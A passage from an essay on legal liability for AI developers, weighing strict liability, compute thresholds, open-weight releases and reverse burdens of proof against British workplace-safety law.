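Keeping the dispute out of the criminal courts doesn't entirely remove the risk of punishing a developer that did nothing wrong. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable regardless of fault and let a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation disrupts critical infrastructure.

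### Small and open-weight developers

Evidence is expensive, and thorough safety tests may cost a start-up as much as they cost a large company. The bill deals with this by covering only developers that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that each state could change. It exempts universities, ordinary users and independent businesses that build products on someone else's model. A reverse burden could have a similar threshold. But training methods improve, so developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model with less computing than any fixed threshold.

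Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, have a further reason to object, because they can't watch how people use the copies or take them back. They may therefore struggle to prove anything about an accident years later. The bill would still make them strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by models that others derived from theirs. Strict liability would also disregard the benefits of open release, which Ramakrishnan argues can make people safer by letting independent researchers study a model or helping defenders find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

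The argument from knowledge is also weaker for open-weight models. Anyone, including the prosecution's experts, can test the model that caused the harm. The developer still has private information about its training data and the safeguards it rejected, but it is the sole holder of much less of the evidence. But because an open-weight release is irreversible, there is good reason to demand a convincing argument from the developer before release.

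### Who should lose when nobody can tell

Inspectors, disclosure orders and cost thresholds could settle much of this argument. They would not settle the insulin case if the court had every document and honest experts still could not say whether another month of testing was reasonable. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer fault from a malfunction as clear as the one in that case. Without a clear malfunction, the injured person would bear the loss under negligence law, while the developer would bear it under a reverse burden.

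The argument for placing the burden on the developer is that it chose to release the model while the question was open, and it could have run the test. It can also spread the cost across its customers, which a bereaved family cannot do. However, if developers withdraw from medicine to avoid paying for unexplained accidents, patients whose diabetes the model would have controlled better also lose. Those patients are not in court and may never be identified.

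Whether a developer should have to prove it did enough depends on what the losing side stands to lose. A company can usually recover from a delayed release, and compensation goes to somebody who needs it, so the developer should generally bear the burden of proof in decisions about release and in claims for compensation, at least if the possible harm is grave. The case for this is weaker in criminal trials, because a conviction compensates nobody and a prison sentence can't be undone once served.

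British law now does nearly the opposite. The widow in *Edwards* and the worker in *Nimmo* benefited from a reverse burden in claims for compensation. Section 40 extended that burden to prosecutions, while section 47 and the 2013 reforms removed most of the statutory claims in which injured people could use it. If an AI system injured someone in Britain, the developer might have to prove in a criminal court that it had done enough, but a victim who sued for negligence would have to prove that the developer had not done enough.
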